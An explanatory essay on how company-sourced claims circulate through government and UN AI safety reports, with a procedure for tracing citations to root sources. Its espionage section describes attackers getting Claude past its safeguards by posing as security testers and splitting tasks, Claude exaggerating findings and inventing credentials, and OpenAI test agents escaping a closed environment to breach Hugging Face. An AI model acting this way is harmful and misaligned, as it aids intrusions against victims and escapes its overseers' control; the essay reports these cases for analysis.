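# Vendor-sourced evidence in government and international AI safety reports: how citation circles form and how to detect them

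## AI safety reports and the company documents they draw on

Governments that want to know how dangerous AI systems are, or may soon become, usually commission an *expert report*, in which experts summarise what is known about AI capabilities, risks and safeguards. International bodies commission them too. Officials read these reports instead of the underlying studies, many of which come from *developers*, the companies that build general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task, such as the ones behind ChatGPT). *Vendors* include both developers and firms that sell related products or advice.

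*Vendor-sourced evidence* is any claim or measurement that originates with a company that has a commercial interest in how others receive it. It is not improper to cite such evidence. Sometimes the company has made the only measurement that exists, and it may well be right. But a policymaker who reads a one-sentence summary often cannot tell whether the result came from a university, a government laboratory or the company selling the product.

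### Who writes the expert reports

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, where governments agreed that they needed a shared scientific account of the most advanced AI. An interim edition came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, narrows its scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. These include cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and effects on jobs and on people's ability to think for themselves.

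The introduction refers to over 100 independent experts, including advisers as well as authors. The writing team has a little over 30 members. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and has final responsibility for the text. He leads two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, and authors from universities, think tanks and research organisations. None of them lists an AI developer as their affiliation. The team had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations.

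More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated people to an Expert Advisory Panel. The report's list of nominating countries does not include the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers. Panel members gave only technical feedback. The secretariat consisted of nine staff from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and five from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec where Bengio also works.

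Outside specialists first review early drafts of the parts they know about. A consolidated draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, representatives of civil society and industry, and two dozen senior advisers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The writers consider the feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate".

The 2026 edition lists eighteen companies as industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So the companies whose documents the report cites also commented on how it used them. An employee who ran a test may spot a misreading that nobody outside the company could catch, but may also press for gentler wording. The acknowledgements name the reviewers but do not print their comments, so outsiders cannot tell how often either happened. The reviewer categories also do not reliably show who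 has industry ties. NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, appears under civil society, and a long list of informal reviewers omits their employers.

The same project issues shorter Key Updates between editions. *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) covers technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

Two national bodies, by contrast, test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published its first report on trends across the models it had tested in December 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes evaluations of particular models, such as its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These are *third-party evaluations*,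 meaning that somebody other than the model's developer runs the test. When the developer tests its own model, that is *first-party evaluation*. The definitions are clear, but in practice a government tester still relies on the developer for access to a closed model before its release. Testers don't need the developer to provide access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters.

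The newest expert body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The panel first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July. The report covers much more ground than Bengio's team did, including education, agriculture, human rights and child safety, and cites 386 references. The members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. At least one works for an AI developer. Joëlle Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, as The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026) noted.

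Shorter briefs on single subjects follow the annual report. The first examines how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced this brief on 21 September. Another covers what countries need to benefit from AI, and UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises it. The web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report* links the next annual report to a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

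The UN report and the *International AI Safety Report* are not fully independent. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other UN panellists, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN report also cites it repeatedly, including for its account of how much information developers withhold. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be, though the overlap doesn't make either report wrong.

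### What companies publish, and what for

Expert reports cite at least seven kinds of company document. Companies write each kind for their own purposes, and informing expert reports is rarely the main one.

| Document | What the company writes it to do | What report writers take from it |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Accompany a new model, set out the developer's tests, the risks it found and its safeguards, and so support the decision to release | Test results from before release |
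| Technical report | Explain how a model or method works and show how well it performs | Design details and benchmark scores |
| Safety framework | State which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them | Thresholds and commitments |
| Threat report | Describe misuse that the company detected, and show that it acted | Real cases of misuse |
| Usage study | Show, from the company's own logs, what people do with its product | Patterns and scale of use |
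| Commissioned survey | Give a firm figures on attitudes or adoption that it can publicise | Percentages of firms or people |
| Product page or executive's post | Announce, explain and sell | Features, dates, headline numbers |

The UN panel's reference list has examples of most of these. It includes the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, technical reports from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, an Anthropic threat report on cyber espionage, and an Anthropic paper on analysing users' conversations while protecting their privacy. It also includes a McKinsey page on trust in AI and a post by Google's chief executive about the company's cloud conference.

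What a document is for affects what it can prove. Take safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and for the question of what a company has promised, the framework is the best source there could be. It is poor evidence that the company kept the promise. In a passage that Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes, Bengio's team lists the degree to which companies meet their voluntary commitments among the things nobody has established. The UN panel adds that developers set their own risk thresholds, with no standard evaluation and no outside verification. (It cites two Anthropic documents for this, so a company source can perfectly well support a criticism of companies.)

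Threat reports are harder to assess as evidence. A company that catches criminals using its product has direct evidence of misuse, and publishing it may not help sales. But the company chooses which cases to publish, and readers get only its account. Others may also cite a case in support of claims it doesn't fit. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites Anthropic's espionage report in a passage on open-source models, as an example of malicious use that nobody can cut off after release. But the campaign used Anthropic's own closed model, and the company did cut off access. The report is reasonably good evidence that attackers use AI, but much weaker evidence about open models in particular.

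### Why report writers cannot do without developers

Only developers can see some of the information that AI safety reports need. Leaving out company documents would be the simplest way to avoid citation circles, but it would create gaps where policymakers most want answers.

Bengio and colleagues note that leading AI companies use more capable systems internally than they offer to the public. Anyone who wants to know what these unreleased models can do must ask the developer or wait for their release.

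The Second Key Update by Bengio and colleagues reports that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models with extra safeguards because their own pre-release testing could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. This is one of the most consequential claims in the recent literature on AI risk, and it originated inside the three companies. Being unable to rule out the danger falls short of showing that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help.

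Developers' logs are almost the only record of what people ask a chatbot, how often they ask it for something criminal, and what AI agents do inside the developers' own test systems. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach counts about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. No outsider could produce that count without records from OpenAI. With open-weight models, even the developer can't see what people do with copies they download and run on their own machines.

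Of these, companies guard training data most routinely. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons for this, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but point out that withholding the data can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. The data also matters for safety. Researchers have shown that filtering it can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats, so an auditor who cannot see the data is missing much of what explains the model's behavior.

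Outsiders who doubt a developer's result cannot repeat the work, the way they would in most sciences, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio's team cites an estimate that the cost has grown about 3.5 times each year since 2020, which would put the largest training runs above $1 billion by 2027. University groups can study finished models and smaller ones, but they cannot retrain a leading model to check one of its developer's decisions.

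The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that, despite some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is standard. China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as transparency disclosures and incident reporting. If these measures work, dependence on voluntary disclosure should shrink, but legally required disclosures are still companies' accounts of their own products.

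Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which arises because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the risks. This makes company documents more attractive, because they come early, often on the day a model is released, when independent studies of it have barely begun.

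### Terms for following a claim to its source

The *International AI Safety Report* uses an asterisk to mark each *industry-affiliated reference*, which it defines as a work that a for-profit AI company published or that has at least half its authors affiliated with one. This label only partly overlaps with vendor-sourced evidence, because it depends on who wrote or published the cited document rather than where the claim originated. For example, a newspaper article that repeats a developer's figure would have no asterisk, even though the figure came from the developer.

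Sorting out such cases requires finding the *root source*, the document in which a claim's data or observation first appears. A *citation chain* is a series of documents, each citing the one before, that leads back to the root source. In a *citation circle*, the documents support a claim by citing one another, with no data from outside the set. Several citations may also lead back to the same root source, which makes a claim look broadly supported when it rests on one observation. In the sketch below, an arrow means "cites".

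```
CHAIN         expert report → news article → system card (data)

CIRCLE        brief A → brief B → brief C → brief A (no data)

SHARED ROOT   expert report → news article  → system card (data)
              expert report → policy brief  → the same system card
              expert report → survey paper  → the same system card
```

The Second Key Update contains a real citation chain. One of its charts shows how often attackers succeed with prompt injection, the use of inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. Given ten attempts, they succeed about half the time. The caption credits a 2025 paper by Zou and colleagues, "cited in" a 2025 Anthropic document. Both references carry the asterisk. Bengio's team printed the whole path, which is good practice and makes checking easy.

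Pure circles are rarer, because authors mostly cite work older than their own, but they can form when organizations publish reports in series. The UN panel states that government experts mostly see what developers choose to share, and it cites the *International AI Safety Report* for this. If a later edition of that report cited the UN panel for the same statement, and neither cited anything else, the citations would be circular. A single source can also appear as two within one reference list. The UN panel's list gives the *International AI Safety Report 2026* two numbers, 10 and 21, so anyone who counts numbered references will count that report twice.

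*Evidence age* is the time between the date of a measurement and the date a reader relies on it. Bengio's team drew on work published before December 2025, so for a reader in October 2026, the newest publications it used are at least ten months old, and the measurements in them are older. Once readers know where a report's evidence came from, they can also run a *leave-out test*, which removes one class of sources and checks which conclusions still stand. For the biological-weapons finding, they would set aside the three developers' internal tests and assess how much evidence the remaining studies provide on whether a model can help a novice.

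## How one company's claim becomes several citations

A claim from one company can reach a policymaker with half a dozen references attached, even if everyone involved acted in good faith. First, the company chooses what to publish. Journalists, lawyers, consultants and academics restate the claim, and an expert report cites some of these restatements, perhaps alongside the original. Later documents cite the expert report. If the company also cites the report in support of the same claim, the citations form a circle.

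### What companies choose to publish

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers report about their own models' social impacts with what outsiders report. It covered 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 sources from after release, 211 of them entirely by third parties. Each report was scored on seven social impact topics: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to make the result meaningful. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports averaged 2.64.

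Part of that gap probably comes from the scoring. A developer's report gets a zero for every topic it leaves out, while a university paper on bias is in the sample because its authors measured bias. The scores also measure detail, and a detailed test can still be bad. The scores are more useful for seeing which topics developers prefer. The table gives average scores for release-time reports from companies and from academic developers, though the academic figures are rough because they cover only eight models.

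| Topic | Companies | Academic developers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.70 | 1.62 |
| Environmental costs | 0.59 | 1.50 |
| Financial costs | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Privacy | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| All seven topics | 0.56 | 0.77 |

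(No sector scored above 0.77 on these reports, so the 0.77 average for all first-party reporting must rest on a wider set, possibly one with results that developers published after release.)

Companies score highest on sensitive content. Reuel's team interviewed ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025, and one attributed the high scores to firms' worry about their reputation and to the fact that corporate risk management already covers toxic output. One interviewee said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that companies were playing down bias because of the political climate. Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies that feared looking bad reported nothing.

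Environmental costs are the clearest case of developers choosing not to report. The average score fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Developers had already shown that they could report these costs, so difficulty doesn't explain the fall. Privacy and labour are different because researchers lack reliable methods for measuring them.

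The study's ten anonymous interviews are weak evidence for claims about motive, and some of its co-authors disclose that they had contributed to models or evaluations it scored. The study also leaves out biological weapons and similar dangers, which matter most to people who write expert reports. It is good evidence that developers report selectively, but it doesn't show how selective they are about catastrophic risks.

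A reader might notice that a topic is missing, but selective reporting of results on the same topic is harder to spot. Suppose a model is dangerous, and its developer runs five independent tests, each with a 20% chance of giving a reassuring result by luck. The chance of at least one reassuring result is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The developer could then publish only that result without saying anything false.

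To see how much this weakens the evidence, suppose also that a safe model would pass each test 90% of the time. If the developer runs one test and publishes the result whatever it is, a pass is 4.5 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. A reader who started at even odds should now be 82% confident that the model is safe. If the developer instead runs five tests and shows only the best, a safe model will almost always have a pass to show, but so will a dangerous one 67% of the time. The ratio drops to about 1.5 and the reader's confidence should drop to 60%, although the published sentence is the same in both cases. (Real tests of one model often share blind spots, so the 67% would usually be somewhat lower.)

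SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of the 31 had a published result by launch day. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the news accounts don't explain the remaining 13.

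The counting rules partly explain the low percentage. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) gives the most detail on them. SemiAnalysis counted 741 product models and 116 research models, and did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its largest model thoroughly and then released it in six sizes would score one out of six. Companies also name and divide their versions differently, and SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies on safety.

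The count also cannot show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figures. Reuel's team did score developers from both countries on its seven social topics. Release reports averaged 0.31 for Chinese developers and 0.72 for American ones, both low on a scale that runs to 3.

Outsiders can't tell whether a company ran a test without publishing it or never ran it. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model, the system card mentioned no safety evaluations. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* called the omission apparent negligence, but conceded that DeepSeek might have run tests and kept them private. Governments can also affect what a company publishes. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes how the Chinese developer Z.ai took down a list on its website of software vulnerabilities its model had found.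 The company now says that future findings will go through state databases.

### How restatement changes a claim

News outlets in at least five languages repeated the SemiAnalysis count, mostly through Reuters. In *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA*, the French version of the Reuters story, Baptista stresses that the count covers only what companies disclosed, not tests they may have run privately. The Russian agency Prime omitted that caveat from the headline of its version, *Reuters* (2026), where it claimed that Chinese companies were hiding the truth about the safety of their models and attributed the claim to Reuters.

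In Taiwan, UDN's *路透：中國AI開發商僅對3.6%已發表模型公布安全測試* also introduced a numerical error by describing the nine early disclosures as additional ones, which would make 40 in total. Lianhe Zaobao's *研究公司称中国AI开发商只为一小部分模型公布安全测试结果*, from Singapore, reported the figures correctly. A reader who searches for the 3.6% figure can easily find six articles that all rest on one firm's count.

Like journalists, law firms and consultancies restate a company's claim, in memos to clients who want to hear about new risks. Academics write papers with company staff. Evaluators may publish their own accounts, with varying independence from the developer that pays them or gives them access. Each restatement adds a new name to the claim and usually shortens it.

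Companies also fund academic research, and the papers they fund may mostly cite one another. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined this in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, using 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They used the papers' acknowledgements to sort them into those with industry funding, other funding (public or non-profit) and no funding. They then calculated the share of each group's citations that went to industry-funded papers, and compared the industry-funded group's share with the average across groups.

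The industry-funded group's share was 2% above the average. Gnewuch and Ruas call this moderate, and the other two groups favoured their own group's work more strongly. The paper's full title includes the phrase "greater insularity", which is hard to reconcile with these results. On this evidence, AI researchers tend to cite work funded like their own, and industry-funded researchers do so least.

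Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded ones. Some of this gap reflects usefulness. For example, researchers widely cite the paper that introduced PyTorch, Meta's free machine-learning library. The link between funding and citations is also weaker than Gnewuch and Ruas imply. They report a correlation of 0.133 and interpret it as explaining 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the share explained is normally the square of the correlation, which here is less than 2%.

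The data also stop in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they start from conference papers. Industry's share of these papers fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies were moving to their own channels, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4 report. Companies also publish their system cards, safety frameworks and threat reports in those channels, so the study is little help in deciding whether today's company documents form citation circles.

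### Into the expert report, and perhaps back to the company

A claim may already appear in several places when an expert report's writers find it. Suppose they support one sentence with a developer's threat report, a law firm's memo about that report and a newspaper article. The *International AI Safety Report* would mark only the threat report with an asterisk, so a reader who set aside that reference would still count two sources that appear to come from outside the developer.

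The expert report then becomes a source itself, with more standing than anything it cites. If someone cites both the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel for a claim about how much developers withhold, the claim will seem to have the support of two international bodies, although the panel relied on the report for it.

Developers also cite each other. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI justifies some of the principles in its April 2025 safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, by referring to similar documents from Meta and Anthropic. OpenAI prioritises dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (beyond what already exists) and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and it credits Meta with informing these criteria.

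A citation of this kind can show that another company agrees with the criteria, but not that they pick out the right dangers, and they may not be based on any measurement. The criteria matter because OpenAI used them to choose three areas for systematic evaluation: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. Coggins and colleagues compared these areas with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at MIT and concluded that OpenAI's framework gives low priority to 21 of the categories.

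That comparison is a little harsh, because the framework is meant only for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and the MIT list includes much smaller ones. But if companies borrow their criteria from each other, they will tend to test for the same things, and the evidence available to expert reports will have the same gaps. Companies can also treat each other's conduct as a reason to act. According to Coggins and colleagues, the framework allows OpenAI's chief executive to deploy more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers have done so.

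The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites developers' frameworks to describe how companies manage risk. One of these is OpenAI's framework, which itself cites Meta's and Anthropic's. If the frameworks agree, the companies may seem to have reached the same conclusion independently, even though some of them had read each other's frameworks.

These citations would form a circle only if one of these companies cited the *International AI Safety Report* for principles that the report had taken from companies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework could not have cited the Second Key Update, which appeared seven months later, but a newer framework could. Until somebody finds such a citation, the documents form a chain that leads back to companies' own judgement.

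### The AI-run espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected spies using Claude Code, its AI programming tool, to break into computer networks. It published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) in November. The company named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into what Anthropic calls a handful of them.

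The attackers told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm test defences, and broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own.

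Anthropic does not define what its 80–90% figure is a percentage of. It refers to the pace of activity, the number of requests and patterns of use, but gives no formula. In one of its examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude spends two to six hours extracting a database and the human spends five to twenty minutes. Measured in time, Claude's share in these examples ranges from 86% to 99%, so the 80–90% figure probably measures something other than time, or includes human work that the examples leave out.

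Anthropic had mixed interests in telling this story. Spies' use of Claude was embarrassing, but it also advertised how capable Claude is, and Anthropic went on to argue that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. To its credit, the company reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that didn't work. It had less evidence for suggesting that the case probably reflects how other companies' leading models behave, because, as it acknowledged, it could see only how people used Claude.

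Anthropic's own web summary changed the claim. The full report gives Claude's share as 80–90% of tactical work, but the summary, which has the same title, gives it as 80–90% of the whole campaign. The summary also stated at first that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which was hundreds of times too high. A day later Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anyone who copied the original figure on the first day would have had to return to the page to learn of the correction.

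Outsiders changed the claim further. Paul, Weiss' client memo, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, credits Anthropic in one sentence and then continues without attribution. It also dates the announcement to 14 November, a day late. In the trade press, *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Underhill, 2025) gives only the top of the range. The AI Track's *Anthropic Reports Cyber-Espionage Campaign by Chinese State Group* makes the company's allegation sound like a confirmed fact.

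| Source | Share of the work credited to AI | Change from the full report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full report | 80–90% of tactical operations | |
| Anthropic, web summary | 80–90% of the campaign | Covers strategic work too |
| Paul, Weiss | 80 to 90% of the operation | Attribution dropped from the sentence |
| Underhill | Up to 90% of intrusion activity | Lower end of the range gone |
| The AI Track | 80–90% of the espionage | Anthropic "confirmed" it |

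Outside researchers could verify very little. They wanted *indicators of compromise*, traces such as the address of an attacker's computer or the tools used in an attack, which let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts the lack of indicators in Anthropic's report with the detailed ones in a warning about Chinese state espionage from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign partners.

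Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, made the same complaint and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Anthropic had also written that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, but the two sides disagreed about how much that mattered. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

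The claim may still be true. Victims may need to finish their own investigations before they speak, and governments have to coordinate before blaming another state, as SC Media pointed out at the time. Anthropic notified authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations, so people outside the company may well hold confirming evidence that readers of the public report can't see.

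The doubts also spread by repetition. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, wrote on social media that he wanted to see the logs. The technology site Ars Technica reported his post, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* repeated that report. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* also relied on Ars Technica. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported both alarm and scepticism. Anyone counting articles would overestimate how many people had examined the evidence on either side.

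As far as its web summary shows, Anthropic did not publicly address the main criticism. The summary lists only two edits, a corrected request rate and an extra link to the full report. Anthropic had said it was publishing the case to help others strengthen their defences, but defenders said they needed the missing indicators to do that.

Colville recounts how OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of a closed test environment and then breached Hugging Face. The breach makes Anthropic's account more plausible and weakens some sceptics' earlier doubts that AI agents could carry out such an attack at all. But it doesn't establish what happened in September 2025 or whether 80–90% is the right figure.

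Malpedia, a threat library run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, has since added an entry for the report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The entry names Anthropic as the author and includes two more Anthropic threat reports among its related items. It is a catalogue record, though its Fraunhofer address might look like independent confirmation in a list of references.

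The UN panel cited Anthropic's report directly, so its readers can at least see where the claim came from.

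## Tracing a claim back to its first source

A reader can find the basis for a claim in an expert report by opening the documents it cites, then the documents those cite, continuing until they reach data or run out of sources. This takes more patience than expertise. It also reveals problems that can't be seen in a reference list, such as a cited document that supports only a weaker claim or never mentions the subject.

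### The procedure

1. Write the claim as one sentence that could turn out to be false. Keep its date and its strength ("may", "did", "could not rule out"). If it makes two claims, trace each separately.
2. List every document that the report cites for the claim, including those it cites where it repeats the claim on another page.
3. Open each document and find the passage on the claim. Note the page and date, and save a copy of anything on the web, since pages can change, as Anthropic's summary of the GTG-1002 campaign did.
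4. Label the document. *New data* means that it contains a measurement or observation of its own that supports the claim. *Repeat* means that it passes on somebody else's. *Weaker* means that it supports only a narrower or more cautious claim. *No support* means that it contradicts the claim or never addresses it.
5. For every repeat, list the documents it cites for the claim and return to step 3. Do the same for a weaker document that relies on others. When a citation leads to a document that already has a label, record the link and move on.
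6. Draw a graph, with a dot for each document and an arrow from each document to the ones it cites for the claim.
7. Count the dots with new data, which are the root sources, and look for loops.
8. Search separately for data on the claim that none of these documents cites.

The labels in step 4 record whether a document supports the claim and whether it has evidence of its own. Automated citation checkers tend to check only for support. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025), for example, sorts citations into supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain. Every citation in a chain could be rated as supported even if the last document offered only a guess.

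In graph theory, a loop is a *strongly connected component* of two or more documents, meaning that a reader can start at any of them, reach all the others by following citations, and return to the start. Software finds these groups almost instantly. A reader can check a small graph by hand by crossing out every document that cites nothing else in the graph, then repeating with what remains until nothing more can be crossed out. If any documents remain, at least one loop is among them; otherwise there is no loop. A loop is a citation circle only if none of its documents contains data or leads through citations to data outside the loop.

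A branch of the trace ends when it reaches new data, a document that makes the claim without citing a source, or a document that the reader can't obtain. Sometimes no branch reaches data. *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications”* quotes a reviewer who highlights the finding that "no single primary source of the claim could be identified" for a claim about how many physicians die by suicide. Each branch ended in an uncited claim, a document that didn't appear to contain the claim, or a document that the researchers couldn't open.

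Traces can grow quickly. If every document cites three others for the claim and the trail runs four steps back, the reader has 120 documents to check (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). At a guess of 20 minutes each, that takes 40 hours. Real traces are usually smaller because authors cite the same few sources, so the branches merge.

When to stop tracing a claim depends on the question. A reader who wants to know whether anyone outside the company has measured something can stop at the first sound outside measurement, but finding out how many people have measured it requires following every branch. A reader who runs out of time should list the unopened documents as unopened and not count them as support.

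### Greenberg's study of a medical belief

In 2009, Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, showed how much this kind of tracing can uncover. He traced a claim about sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres.

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, searched 766 papers for statements that β amyloid and related molecules were abnormally and specifically present in the muscle of patients with inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers that discussed the molecules. These contained 675 citations on the claim, of which 636 supported it, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical.

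He then compared ten papers that had experimental data on the claim. The four that supported it all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres.

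The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, and the six critical papers received 6%. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so other authors seem to have been avoiding the findings rather than the researchers.

Greenberg also counted *citation paths*, the routes a reader can take from one paper to another by following citations. He found 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. These counts exaggerate the amount of evidence, because a paper that cites three reviews, each of which cites four experiments, creates twelve paths to experiments without adding an observation. The counts are more useful for showing which papers the paths pass through. A single review article was on 63% of all paths, and 95% ran through four reviews by the same research group, none of which contained data on the claim.

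Greenberg named the ways in which authors had distorted the evidence:

| Distortion | What authors do | Example from his network |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignore papers that conflict with the claim | Six critical papers shared 6% of citations |
| Amplification | Cite papers that have no data on the claim | Four reviews carried 95% of paths |
| Citation diversion | Cite a paper but change its meaning | Three papers cited as confirmation a study that found no β amyloid in three of its five patients |
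| Citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | "May represent early changes" became a statement that the changes come first |
| Dead-end citation | Cite a paper that doesn't address the claim | 9 of 37 citations on whether β amyloid appears early |
| Back-door invention | Cite conference abstracts as if they were full papers | 17 citations to 12 abstracts |

Greenberg added the term *title invention* for papers whose titles report experimental results that the papers don't contain. Ten years later, the three diverted citations in the table had led to 7,848 citation paths supporting the claim. He also obtained nine funded grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and found citation bias or invention in eight.

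To test whether citation bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which authors who supported the claim also cited the critical findings. Five of the six neglected papers then became "authorities" by his measure of influence. This is good evidence that selective citation made the belief look settled, though it doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead. Greenberg studied why people believed the claim and did not test whether it was true. Sorting the citations took judgement, and a second investigator checked only 17% of the papers.

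Step 8 is there because a reader who only followed citations backwards through this literature would nearly always have arrived at the four supportive papers. Greenberg found the other six by searching a medical database for every paper on the subject, cited or not.

Researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 studies, most of them on surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. An article that questioned whether the surgery works received two citations. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol* found that papers reporting harm from bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than those with negative results. Selective citation can therefore make a risk look larger as well as smaller.

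Raw citation counts also favour older papers. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* corrects for this by dividing a paper's citations by the number it could have received. A 2011 paper on swimming pools and childhood asthma had only 11 citations, compared with 26 for the most cited paper, but it could have received at most 12.

### How often citations fail

The best recent estimate of how often citations misreport their sources comes from medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 citations against their sources. It estimates that 16.9% of citations were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About half of those, or 8.0% of all citations, were major errors, which usually means that the source did not support the claim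 at all. Minor errors included writing "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not improved since this research began in the 1980s.

A further 5.3% were *secondary quotations*, where the author cited a document that had itself taken the finding from somewhere else. These match the "repeat" label. Many researchers count them as errors because a reader who looks up the cited document doesn't find the original evidence there.

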